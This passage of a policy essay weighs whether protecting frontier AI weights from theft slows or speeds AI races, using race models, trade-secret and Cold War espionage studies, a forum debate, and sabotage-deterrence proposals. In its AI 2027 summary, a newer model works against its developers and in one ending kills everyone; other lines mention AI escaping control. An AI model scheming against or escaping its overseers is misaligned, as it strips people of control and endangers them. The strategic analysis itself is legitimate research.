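Theft isn't in the model, but it could enter through *κ* or *π*. If rivals can soon erase a head start by stealing the leader's AI model, decisiveness (*κ*) falls, and halving it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Halving *π* has the same effect because the two are multiplied together. But *π* halves only if the prize loses two thirds of its value while *B*, the ordinary value of every company, stays the same. If theft halves both the prize and *B*, *π* doesn't change and the companies race as hard as before. Theft therefore slows a race between existing developers only if it hurts the winner more than the others.

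The model also leaves out Jordan's main mechanism, which is that investors may decide a company isn't worth funding if it is easy to steal from. In the model, each developer's computing power doubles every six months regardless of how much the developer expects to earn.

### How far theft resembles open source

If one of three developers steals from the other two, it gets their findings without sharing its own, and the two victims can still get ahead of each other. Even if all three could steal each other's models the moment they were finished, this would mainly remove the contest. If each developer still did its research in secret, it would bear only a third of the danger its research added. That case is closest to the table's row with a 12% chance of catastrophe, not the one with 6%, and real theft is far less immediate and mutual.

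Theft usually happens after a delay. Gan notes that if developers publish their findings after a delay, each has a head start for that long, which restores part of the race, and the same applies to theft. The racing condition concerns the gain from being one month ahead of level rivals, and a thief who always takes three months to get in does not reduce that gain. Late theft mostly shortens long leads. It may also lead the thief to do less research of its own, because it will never be more than three months behind. The thief may get only part of what it needs, such as weights without the methods for training the next model.

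The model also leaves out foreign rivals, although a foreign intelligence service is the most likely thief of a well-guarded AI system. A government might value AGI for its military use and care little about the commercial prize, so neither *Π* nor *κ* describes its incentives well.

Theft can also create another racer. A company several years behind could compete for the prize if it stole a frontier model, had plenty of chips and hired good engineers. In the same model of the race, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four. With each extra developer, the others have one more rival to win the prize from, and every developer bears a smaller share of the danger it creates. Gan also tried a version where every developer adds a fixed amount of danger. Developers sometimes slowed down as their number grew, but the total danger still increased in every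 calculated case, up to five developers.

These two effects of theft work against each other, and the racing condition lets us compare them. If theft adds a fourth frontier developer, the right-hand side rises from 8.3% to 10.6%. To bring it back to 8.3%, and the race back to its original speed, theft would also have to reduce decisiveness, or how useful a head start is, by about a quarter.

A criminal gang that steals a model to extort money does little to lower the value of winning and doesn't add a racer, because it takes few customers from the winner and doesn't develop the model further. Stopping it therefore has little effect on the race. Theft by an existing frontier developer lowers the value of winning without adding a racer, so Jordan's argument works best there. Theft by a government that is years behind but has large data centres is the difficult case, because it might both lower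 the value of winning and add a racer.

### Why investors pay for something thieves could take

*Hot Take* left open why investors had given OpenAI $40 billion, and much larger sums have followed. Google announced plans to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that Meta is seeking up to $95 billion and that some investors value Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion.

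Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Its operating loss for that half-year was $693 million, down from $2.14 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Anthropic's security is probably at or below SL3, so a good intelligence service could copy the models that bring in this revenue.

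A thief who copies the weights does not get the data centres. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that the chip and server rentals Anthropic has signed up for since late 2025 will cost $417 billion or more, almost 13 times its annual revenue at the rate of early 2026. The contracts with SpaceXAI will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic's revenue averaged $2.7 billion a month in the first half of the year. A terrorist group can do harm with a few dozen rented chips, but someone who wanted to take over Anthropic's customers would need capacity on roughly Anthropic's scale. Few thieves have that, though some governments and large rivals do.

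Models also go out of date quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter came from models less than six months old, and none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has led the market for long, so a thief would have to break in again for every important release. Open-weight models, which Epoch AI puts about four months behind, already limit how long a model can earn a high price. If a thief needs a month to copy a model and set it up, theft can shorten that time by at most three months. Investors who accept a four-month lead have already accepted most of the loss that Jordan describes.

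Many customers pay for more than the weights. Financial Express reports that by the end of September more than 11,900 customers, including over half of the Fortune 500, had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year. Large companies want a supplier that keeps the service running, signs contracts and takes responsibility for mistakes. Yeni Şafak reports that open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August on Vercel, a platform for software developers, yet Anthropic received nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers evidently pay a lot for a better or more dependable service even when they could download a fairly good model for free.

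Thieves have trouble selling to those customers. A company that openly offered stolen Claude weights could expect a lawsuit, and no bank would knowingly buy from it. The thief could disguise the model, or use it to train a slightly different one, but would still have to win trust as a new supplier. A spy agency doesn't have this problem because it uses the model itself. So theft by states may hardly reduce commercial income while destroying most of the military advantage.

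Copying can still do harm, because a thief able to run a stolen model on a large scale would add to the competition that is already lowering prices. According to Morningstar data, the price of AI text processing has fallen 97% since the end of 2024, from $17 to 50 cents, mostly through ordinary competition. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic reduced the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Axios judged that AI is unlikely to be a winner-take-all market, since most large investors will in effect hold a bit of every company. Such investors don't need any one developer to win, and they lose little if a theft moves customers from one company they own to another.

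This answers Jordan's puzzle for the AI business as it is now, but less well for AGI. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, investors are paying about 22 times Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so they expect revenue to grow a lot. According to thezvi, the core of Anthropic's plan is AI that improves itself, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals without such AI. If AI does improve itself, a few months alone with the best model could matter much more than in today's market. The thief would also gain much more, because a stolen model could help build the next one.

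So far, investment has grown enormously even though states could probably steal the product. The risk of theft can't be deterring investors much, so reducing it probably won't attract much extra money. These figures don't show how much more investors would have spent if theft were impossible. The figures suggest that Jordan is right about the direction of the effect on investment, but that the effect of a single security measure is small.

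### Why firms pay for models that they give away

The last puzzle in *Hot Take* is why anyone pays to train open-weight models. Their developers give away the weights a thief would steal, so Jordan's argument predicts that these models shouldn't exist.

Some developers of open-weight models make money by running them for customers. Few customers own the roughly 35 chips that Kimi K3 needs, and those who would rather not rent chips can pay Moonshot to run it for them. Yeni Şafak reports that Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Other companies can host an open-weight model, so the profit on each customer is probably thin, but the developer knows the model best and has it first.

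Other companies don't depend on selling models. A firm that sells chips or cloud computing benefits when good models are free, because its customers then spend more on running them. A company with a large advertising business can give a model away to weaken a competitor that does depend on selling them. Anthropic is an obvious target because nearly all of its revenue comes from AI.

A developer that is behind also has less to lose by publishing its model's weights. It can't charge the leader's price for a model that is four months behind, and publishing can attract users, engineers and outside improvements. If it later catches up, it can stop publishing. Unlike a developer whose model is stolen, it also chooses the release date and can keep its training methods secret.

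So companies will pay for models without having exclusive use of them. But the examples are mostly companies a few months behind the frontier, so they don't show that anyone would pay for the most expensive models on the same terms. If theft were so easy that no developer could stay a month ahead, some but not all of the money for frontier models would probably disappear.

### Evidence from older industries

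Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, studied how companies' research spending changes when they can keep their secrets more easily. American states adopted a uniform law on trade secrets at different times, which let Png build an index of how well the law protected secrets and compare it with research spending between 1979 and 1998. For the average company, the law was associated with 3.2% more research spending in pharmaceuticals and 3.1% more in computers and office equipment. Spending did not change significantly in soaps and cleaners or in industrial machinery.

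This supports Jordan, since research spending rose with protection and rose most in high-technology industries and larger companies. AI developers are large, high-technology companies. But the increase was small, and trade-secret laws work differently from security measures. They let a company sue someone who has already taken a secret, which helps against a former employee but does little against a foreign spy.

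Stronger secrecy can slow other people's research even if the company that benefits spends more. *Secrecy and Patents* finds that the same law was associated with 38.6% fewer patents after one year. Because patents disclose how inventions work, rivals had less to learn from. Ganglmair and Reimers (2024), in *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation*, found that patents for processes fell most. They concluded from simulations that inventions building on earlier ones could suffer considerably. Much of what AI developers want to hide is also process, such as how to train a model cheaply.

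Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, in *Trade Secrets and Innovation*, studied a legal doctrine that lets an employer stop inventors from taking jobs where they would inevitably reveal its secrets. They compared inventors in states that adopted it with inventors elsewhere, before and after adoption, and found that the doctrine harmed innovation. But they measured innovation by patents, which fall when companies keep more inventions secret, even if they invent just as much. I would give this result less weight than Png's figures on spending, though it suggests that restricting where researchers can work has different effects from guarding computers.

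Png's estimate can be put into Gan's model to gauge the size of the effect. If a security measure raised every developer's research by 3%, from 50% of its chips to 51.5%, they would finish about five days sooner, and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to roughly 75.3%. Protection from a state might well matter more to an AI developer than a trade-secret law did to a computer maker in the 1980s. But even if research rose by half, to 75% of the chips, the chance of catastrophe would rise only to 79%, because the race in this scenario is already very dangerous.

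The best evidence on actual theft comes from the Cold War. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) studied 189,725 pieces of information that informants passed to East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, from 1970 to 1989. They used keywords to assign these to 16 industries, and tested whether industries that received more stolen information then caught up with their West German counterparts in productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital. The Stasi might have sent spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson also looked only at the flow expected from informants already in place in 1970, and separately at what happened when productive informants stopped reporting.

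A one-standard-deviation increase in stolen information narrowed the productivity gap between East and West Germany by 6.9 percentage points on a logarithmic scale over three years. Both checks gave somewhat larger effects. Theft helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West, and nearly all of the benefit came from a few very valuable items. The published version, Glitz and Meyersson (2020), estimates that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War.

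The effect on the victims matters more for Jordan's argument. Spying had no measurable effect on West German productivity or patenting, so there is no sign that companies did less research because the East was stealing the results. But the two countries sold mostly in separate markets, and Glitz and Meyersson warn that the result might change if thief and victim competed for the same customers, as many AI companies do. West Germany is therefore a better guide to theft by a state that uses a stolen model at home than to theft by a company that competes with its victim.

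East German patenting fell in the industries that received more stolen information, apparently because spying replaced some of the country's own research. Better West German security would probably have made East Germany do more research itself, which is consistent with the argument that security makes the losing side race harder. But in the simulations, extra East German patenting makes up only about a quarter of the productivity lost when the spying stops. If AI is similar, a government that can no longer steal models will put more into its own programme but still advance more slowly than before.

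## If the concern is racing: whether theft shortens the lead and raises fear

Better security makes winning more valuable, but it also gives the leader more time to test its models, study how to control them, or negotiate with whoever is behind. If a rival steals its best model, the leader loses much of that time and may feel it has to rush. Some people who worry about AI therefore think better security would slow a race down, the opposite of what Jordan concluded.

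The most detailed version of this argument comes from tlevin, a commenter in the LessWrong thread where Habryka and Helm-Burger disagreed about misuse. Suppose a company or country, X, has an AI that can do 90% of the work of AI research. X has enough chips to train a much better model in four months. That model could help train a basically superintelligent one (far more capable than people) in another four. A rival, Y, gets hold of the first model, and X knows it. Y has a fifth of X's computing power, so each step would take Y 20 months.

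X should win easily, finishing in eight months to Y's 40, but nobody knows how long a step will take. X is 80% confident that its own next step will take between 2 and 8 months, and equally confident that Y's will take between 5 and 80. Y, with the same confidence, puts its own at between 10 and 40 months and X's at between 1 and 16. Each side's estimates for X and Y overlap, so both think Y might finish first. If they are countries, each fears that the other would use superintelligence to take it over, and neither can reliably check the other's promise to spend half its computing power on safety.

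If Y doesn't steal the model, tlevin supposes it would need about 18 months, and at least 12, to build one as good. X could then count on 17 months (12 plus 5) before Y might have superintelligence, compared with five after a theft. X could use more than half of its computing power for safety and still finish first. It would also have another year to negotiate with Y and find ways for each to check what the other is doing.

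### Checking the numbers

The figures of 5 and 17 months are too low. Five months is the shortest likely time for one step, and Y needs two, so X should count on a lead of about 10 months after a theft and 22 without one. The theft still shortens X's lead by 12 months, so the argument holds.

Whether Y could "easily" win is more doubtful. The ranges fit bell curves on a logarithmic scale, centred on four months a step for X and 20 for Y. If the two sides' errors are unrelated, and a side that is quick at the first step is equally quick at the second, X should think that Y has these chances of finishing first:

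| | X works at full speed | X spends half its computing power on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Y has the stolen model | 9% | 22% |
| Y must first build its own, in 18 months | under 1% | 4% |

A step that is hard for X is probably hard for Y too, which would lower all four figures. But the comparison supports tlevin. If X spends half its computing power on safety, its risk of losing rises by 13 percentage points after a theft and by about four points or less without one.

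The fear in this example comes almost entirely from uncertainty. If both sides knew that a step took X four months and Y 20, X could use 80% of its computing power for safety and still tie with Y after a theft. The theft matters much more if Y has more chips. The next table shows the share of its computing power X could use for safety and still tie with Y, if each step takes as long as expected.

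| Y's computing power | After a theft | No theft, Y 18 months behind | No theft, Y 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of X's | 80% | 86% | 82% |
| Half of X's | 50% | 76% | 60% |
| Equal to X's | 0% | 69% | 33% |

The last column is there because 18 months looks long compared with the four-month lag that Epoch AI reports for open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese. Theft can't take away more of a lead than the leader has. But if AI research speeds up once AI does most of it, a developer might get much further ahead than anyone is now, and it would then lose more from a theft.

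The argument assumes that X uses its lead for caution. X could instead spend the extra year getting further ahead, or using its AI to gain power over everyone else. tlevin recognized this and hoped that transparency rules would let the world know in nearly real time what X was doing, which would put X under enormous pressure to share power and make credible promises. tlevin was much more worried about an X that did everything in secret. Many security measures make secrecy easier, so this version of the case for security also needs disclosure rules. tlevin also granted that more AGI projects might be better than fewer if AI systems are unlikely to escape control but people are likely to use them for coups or invasions.

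X may also be unable to slow down even if it wants to. A measure that keeps foreign spies out of every American developer gives none of them a lead over the others. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are nearly level, and a company that spent half its chips on safety because China was 18 months behind could lose to an American competitor. The companies would have to agree to use the national lead to slow down, or a government would have to impose such an agreement.

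### Security that arrives too late

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in the same thread that the question is when a developer will have extreme security, rather than a choice between security and no security. He described a scenario where the timing matters a great deal. A company builds a model for commercial reasons, undeterred by the risk of theft. The model makes AI research perhaps ten times faster, and China steals it immediately. Soon afterwards the US government secures the company, so later models are safe from theft, but China's research is now much faster too. To stay ahead, the United States races to build AI much smarter than people.

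In this story the victim suffers the disadvantages of both weak and strong security, because the theft has removed its lead and the new security lets whoever wins the race keep the advantage. Greenblatt thought that if extreme security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better negotiating position, and would probably have delayed the most powerful systems for longer. Work on a measure that takes three years to build may therefore have to start well before anyone has a model worth protecting that heavily.

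Greenblatt doubted that a developer without good security would stop work until it had some, particularly if AGI is close. Such a pause would slow the race, but he thought it would probably come at the wrong time, because stopping is more useful once there is a transformative AI to study than shortly before.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a similar course. Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, an American company's model, in early 2027, and the American government then tightens the company's security. Later that year researchers find signs that a newer model is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down while China is only a few months behind. In one ending the committee presses on and the AI eventually kills everyone, and in the other the committee slows down. Both endings start from the same lead,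 so even in this scenario, theft makes the choice harder but does not determine what the leader will do.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, agrees with tlevin and Greenblatt about the effects of theft but has a different aim. In "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness, he most fears that China will steal an AI that can automate AI research just before such systems start to improve themselves rapidly. China could then catch up even from far behind, and both countries would feel forced to skip precautions. He thinks a lead of only one or two months would leave no time to make superintelligence safe, while one or two years would leave reasonable time, for example for an extra six months of research into controlling it.

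Aschenbrenner wants this time for safety, but above all he wants the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence before China. Someone who shares that aim will see a better chance of winning as a benefit of security, while someone who shares Jordan's worry will see it as a drawback. The aim may also affect how China responds. China has less reason to hurry if it believes the United States will use its lead to test carefully and share the benefits. If it believes the United States means to dominate it, a secure American project gives it a reason to spend more or attempt sabotage.

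He is more pessimistic than tlevin about the thief's computing power. He suspects China could build larger data centres than the United States. That would put China in the bottom row of the second table, where a theft leaves X no room for caution. He also argues that stealing algorithmic secrets would help China as much as a chip cluster ten or more times larger. If Y stole X's weights but not the methods used to train them, and Y's own methods needed ten times as much computing power, each step would take Y 200 months instead of 20. The stolen model might reinvent some of the missing methods, since it can do most AI research on its own, but protecting those methods could still give X a good deal more time.

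The strictest measures slow down the developer that adopts them, and Aschenbrenner considers a 10% slowdown. A company might refuse to accept this if its competitors don't, so he thinks all of them should. In tlevin's example, X would need just under nine months instead of eight, a small delay in exchange for keeping a lead of 12 months or more. If every developer slowed down equally, frontier progress would also slow slightly, which people worried about racing should welcome.

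Habryka doubted that any of this is achievable. He expected developers to have no security against states without heroic efforts, because almost nothing built with modern computers has any. He thought keeping weights from a state would be unprecedented, particularly if the machines need an internet connection or thousands of employees need access. If he is right, ordinary security improvements hardly change the race between states. They neither preserve the leader's time, as tlevin hopes, nor make the prize safer, as Jordan fears. Their value comes mostly from stopping theft by criminals and companies.

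### Fear of a rival that nobody can inspect

Habryka, comparing AI to nuclear weapons, also doubted that secure labs would make rivals calmer. Two countries might have equally good AI, yet each might think there is a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be terrible, both will invest more to be safe. Each then sees the other investing more, worries more and invests again. If they could inspect each other's systems, they would learn that they were level and could stop. He guessed that the best stable situation is one where the major nations have access to each other's models, and he suggested that theft could provide that access.

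He also agreed with Jordan that easy theft makes a sprint less tempting, but he thought being able to check on a rival was a bigger benefit. He said he didn't know whether, on balance, protecting models from theft makes races better or worse.

tlevin pointed out several gaps in the comparison with nuclear weapons. A country that copies a rival's model gains the model itself, while counting a rival's warheads provides only information. An AI that does research can also help to build its successor, whereas a warhead is little help in making more warheads. And a country with several thousand warheads gains hardly anything from another thousand, but one that steals a powerful model and leaves it unused may fall disastrously behind a country that uses its own. Habryka accepted that it is very scary if more of the world's resources can use the best AI for AI research, but he suspected that computing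 power will matter more than weights or methods, which would make AI more like nuclear weapons.

Helm-Burger thought that a government with an AI that can do most AI research would not accept its theft just so that the thief could estimate the government's lead more accurately, because such an AI could also help to design better weapons and make factories more productive.

Theft is also a poor substitute for inspection because only the thief learns anything. If Y steals X's model, Y knows what X had on the day of the theft, but X learns nothing about Y and may not even discover that Y has the model. X then has a new reason to worry. Theft would calm both sides only if both stole regularly and successfully, and each believed it had found the other's best model rather than an older one.

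Another participant in the thread suggested giving rivals limited access to a model through an API, the online connection customers use. The rival could then test the model's abilities without getting the weights. Habryka agreed that this would provide much of the same benefit if the rival could be sure it was using the developer's most powerful model and that the developer had not made it seem weaker than it is. He thought both would be very hard to establish.

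But a test shows only the least a developer can do. If a model solves a hard problem, the rival knows the developer has a model at least that good, but if it fails, the developer may have held something back. To stop being afraid, the rival needs to know the most the developer can do, and no set of answers proves that. An inspector would need other evidence, such as records of how the developer used its chips, and access to the building. Someone in the thread put some hope in OpenMined, an organisation that works on tools for giving outsiders controlled access to AI systems. Habryka's instinct was that this sort of confidence is hard to build without leaking secrets.

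API access can also leak a model's abilities through distillation. An inspecting government should be able to ask enough questions to test the model properly but too few to train a copy, so the two sides would have to agree on how many questions it can ask and probably on which topics. This is awkward but much less risky than letting the government take the weights.

Greenblatt was more optimistic. He thought considerable effort could produce good enough checks, and that ordinary spying might provide them even without an agreement. A spy who learns the size of a rival's next training run, or reads the rival's test results, can reduce his government's uncertainty without stealing a model. Measures that stop a thief from copying terabytes of weights mostly do not stop this kind of spying. For example, a limit on how fast data can leave the machines would still let a page of test results through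 in a moment. Measures that keep every employee's knowledge secret would stop much more of this spying, so they are more likely to cause the fear that Habryka describes.

### What models of races predict

Whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's strength is a question that Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied mathematically. Two states compete to be first with a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each has a given capability *x* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. If it wins, *s* is the chance that it can use the technology without a disaster that hurts both states. Safety costs speed, so a state's performance in the race is *k = x − s*. State *i* beats state *j* with the probability

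*P = exp(m·kᵢ) / (exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ))*

where *m* is decisiveness. If *m* is 0, the winner is a matter of luck, and if *m* is enormous, the better performer always wins. At *m* = 6, a state that is level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 65% by cutting its safety by 0.1. Winning without a disaster is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to both sides, and watching the rival win safely is worth 1 − *η*. The symbol *η* (eta) stands for enmity, or how bad it is to lose.

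In the most decisive race, when both states know each other's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of

*s = Δ/η* (or 1, if that is smaller)

where *Δ* is its lead in capability. With an enmity of 0.9 and a lead of 0.6, the leader has about a 67% chance of avoiding a disaster. If a theft halves the lead, the chance falls to 33%. The other state's safety is lower than the leader's by exactly *Δ*, so the leader has turned its whole lead into safety. This is what tlevin expects of X, and in the model it follows from self-interest, because a disaster would hurt the leader too and winning by a wide margin brings it nothing extra. A real government that wants to win by as much as possible, or thinks the danger is exaggerated, would turn less of its lead into safety.

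Knowing a rival's capability can reduce or increase the danger, because states compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. In the high-enmity example that Emery-Xu and colleagues calculated, making capabilities public lowers the total danger when *m* is below 6 and raises it when *m* is above 6.

Two Cold War cases illustrate how better information about a rival can slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. Better information might have prevented that rush. In the case of Sputnik, information sped up the race. The United States had underestimated Soviet progress on satellites and was not in a great hurry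 until the launch in October 1957 showed how close the race was. It then sped up its own programme and had a satellite in orbit four months later. These cases show that both effects can happen, though it is usually possible to find examples that fit a model.

Habryka's proposal works better early in a race than late. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low while nobody knows which ideas will work, and to rise as the remaining steps become clear. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more certain that they could build a bomb. Habryka wants nations to have access to models that might be pivotal, and those would probably appear late, when revealing a close race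 is most likely to make it worse.

In the model, spying lets states learn each other's capabilities but doesn't change them. Theft also improves the thief's capability, as when Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave that effect for later work. A country that only learns how good its rival's AI is may decide that racing is hopeless, whereas stealing the AI would bring it close enough to try. On the other hand, easy theft could make a small head start less useful and so lower decisiveness, which usually makes races safer in this model, as it does in Gan's.

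### When a country that is behind takes risks

Stealing an AI model may change the thief's behavior as well as the victim's. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a state uses a risky technology before it has learned how to make it safe. In the paper's model, two states gradually learn more about a technology. In each period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that is safer because the state understands it better. A disaster hurts both states.

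If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind has little chance of winning with its current capability, the state behind usually does not try to win unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the state behind is fairly capable, it takes the risk of trying while still behind. The paper compares this to runners near the end of a race. A runner far behind gives up, and two who are level have a fair chance of winning honestly, but one who is a little way behind can win only by cutting a corner.

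The effect of theft therefore depends on how far behind the thief is. A country that is years behind may have given up on racing, and a stolen model could bring it back into the race and lead it to cut corners on safety. Y in tlevin's example, with a fifth of the chips and a rival it fears, might be in this position. But if a hostile country is already close enough to take risks to win, catching up completely could make it more careful, because it would no longer need to take them.

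This second possibility seems to conflict with the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, in which a known close race is the most dangerous kind. The difference comes from what catching up involves. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that knows more can get the same performance with less risk. A state that copies weights gets the performance without that knowledge, and may not know which tests the model failed or why the developer had not released it. Stealing weights is therefore less likely to make a state careful than learning the same things through its own research.

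Stafford and colleagues also considered a future in which offensive hacking becomes so good that great powers can no longer keep secrets. Two hostile states at the same level might then behave more carefully than if one were slightly behind. But countries once too far behind to compete would become able to, which could raise the danger dramatically. And any state with a temporary advantage would want to exploit it before someone else copied it. This last point is a direct objection to Habryka's hope that easy theft removes the reason to sprint. A leader who expects to lose a model to theft in three months may stop sprinting, but it may also decide to use the model before then.

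A long lead does not guarantee a better negotiation either. *The IAEA Solution* uses a related model by Stafford and Trager to consider a pact in which the lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being first are high, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states falls within a certain range. Theft could move the gap into or out of that range. It also weakens the leader's offer, because the lagging state doesn't need to make concessions for discoveries it has already stolen.

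### An experiment on falling behind

All of these models assume that people respond to a race according to their payoffs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people actually respond, using 471 participants recruited online and put in pairs, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

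Choosing Unsafe also paid more immediately. In each round, two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, so winning the race mattered far more than the earnings from each round. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

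Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, from the second round on. Players chose Unsafe 58% of the time on average, 64% when the maximum risk was 10% and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Contrary to predictions the researchers made before collecting the data, people did not play more safely with a maximum of 90% than with 60%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers then explored the data for other patterns, and those findings deserve less confidence than a successful prediction would.

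The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. A player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to Unsafe if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the last round. That would raise a 50% chance of switching to about 65%. This result held in every version of the main analysis.

The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is much weaker. If both players had chosen Safe in the last round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, equivalent to going from a 50% chance to 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). By the estimates, players who had just chosen Unsafe were instead slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. Overall, winners had played Unsafe more often than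 losers, but Unsafe moves are faster, so this difference is little evidence about fear.

The players could also see each other's choices and positions throughout, so the experiment does not test Habryka's worry about rivals who cannot inspect each other. Players could not steal, the risk fell only on the player who took it, and the prize was only £2. The experiment therefore gives at best mild support to the idea that a theft makes a leader reckless by bringing a rival closer.

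The copying is more useful for judging security measures. If governments behave at all like these players, what a thief does with a stolen model may matter more than how close it gets to the victim's capabilities. A thief that visibly skips safety tests would push the victim to skip some too. The same pattern suggests that rivals find it easier to stay careful when they can see each other being careful. A developer could show its caution by letting outsiders watch its tests while keeping the weights secure.

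## Between rival states: whether vulnerability deters a race or invites an attack

A state that is losing a race to build AI can steal the leader's model or wreck the leader's machines. If every state expects sabotage, perhaps none will try to get far ahead, but the same expectation could also start a war. Which is more likely depends partly on which threats states protect their AI projects against.

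A foreign agent who gets into a data centre's network could steal the weights or the training methods, which would move his country closer to the leader. He could instead spy on the test results, which would show his government how far ahead the leader is. Or he could sabotage the leader's work by corrupting a training run or turning off the cooling, which would set the leader back. Sabotage can also come from outside, as a missile strike or a blockade of chip supplies. Better security for the weights would not stop a missile, and physical defences that might, such as a bunker, would not stop a bribed employee.

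### Deterrence by the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a strategy based on the threat of sabotage. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

A state that alone had superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons and then dominate them. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise not to, so they would sabotage the project before it was finished. A state that foresees this has little reason to start. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that this differs from nuclear deterrence because the attack is meant to prevent rather than retaliate, so it works even if the sabotaged state never finds out who did it.

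Hendrycks and his co-authors expect states to behave this way by default. Frontier training needs data centres so large and hot that builders can't easily hide them underground, powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years, and most developers' security is lax. States could also raise the pressure by degrees. In the paper, spying is the mildest step, and stealing weights is on a level with covert sabotage. Open attacks are further up. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes these as cyberattacks on data centres or physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

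The threat stops working if a state can build its AI where nobody can reach it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore favour an understanding between states not to fortify AI projects. Their precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's missiles. They also want inspections, and data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

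They don't want terrorists to get hold of models that could help build weapons, though. Of the three levels of information security they compare, they recommend the middle one, which is meant to stop well-resourced terrorist groups and employees who steal for ideological reasons, but not the most capable states. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post presenting the paper, grants that security against states has benefits, but calls it daunting and arguably much less crucial.

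Their recommendation is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, so even people who want AI projects to stay vulnerable to states may be asking for more security than OpenAI and Anthropic now have. Security that stops terrorists but not states is possible only while terrorists are much worse at breaking in than intelligence services are. If criminals start selling the tools that states use today, a developer can't keep terrorists out while staying vulnerable to states.

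### The Manhattan Trap

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to secure its labs and win the race to superintelligence. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a plan is self-defeating even if its two assumptions are true. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states know this and act to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both for the sake of argument and ask what a rival would do.

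A rival that can steal from the American project may keep pace, in which case the project speeds up the rival's progress. If the rival can't steal, it may attack while it still can, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war small. In one war game, the states that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, although players in a game risk much less than governments do.

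Security measures can also make such an attack easier. Extreme security probably means concentrating the work in a few heavily guarded places, which leaves the rival with fewer targets to destroy.

The dilemma has only two cases, theft possible and theft impossible, whereas a real measure changes probabilities. A rough condition for when an attack is worthwhile to the state that is behind is

*q × d × D > E*

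where *d* is the chance that the leader's project will end in domination if nobody interferes, *q* is the chance that sabotage would prevent this, *D* is the harm of being dominated, and *E* is the expected cost of retaliation and escalation. Suppose, for illustration, that *D* is 100, *E* is 10 and *q* is 50%.

| Situation | *d* | *q* | Harm an attack would prevent | Worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
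| The rival can steal models | 15% | 50% | 7.5 | No |
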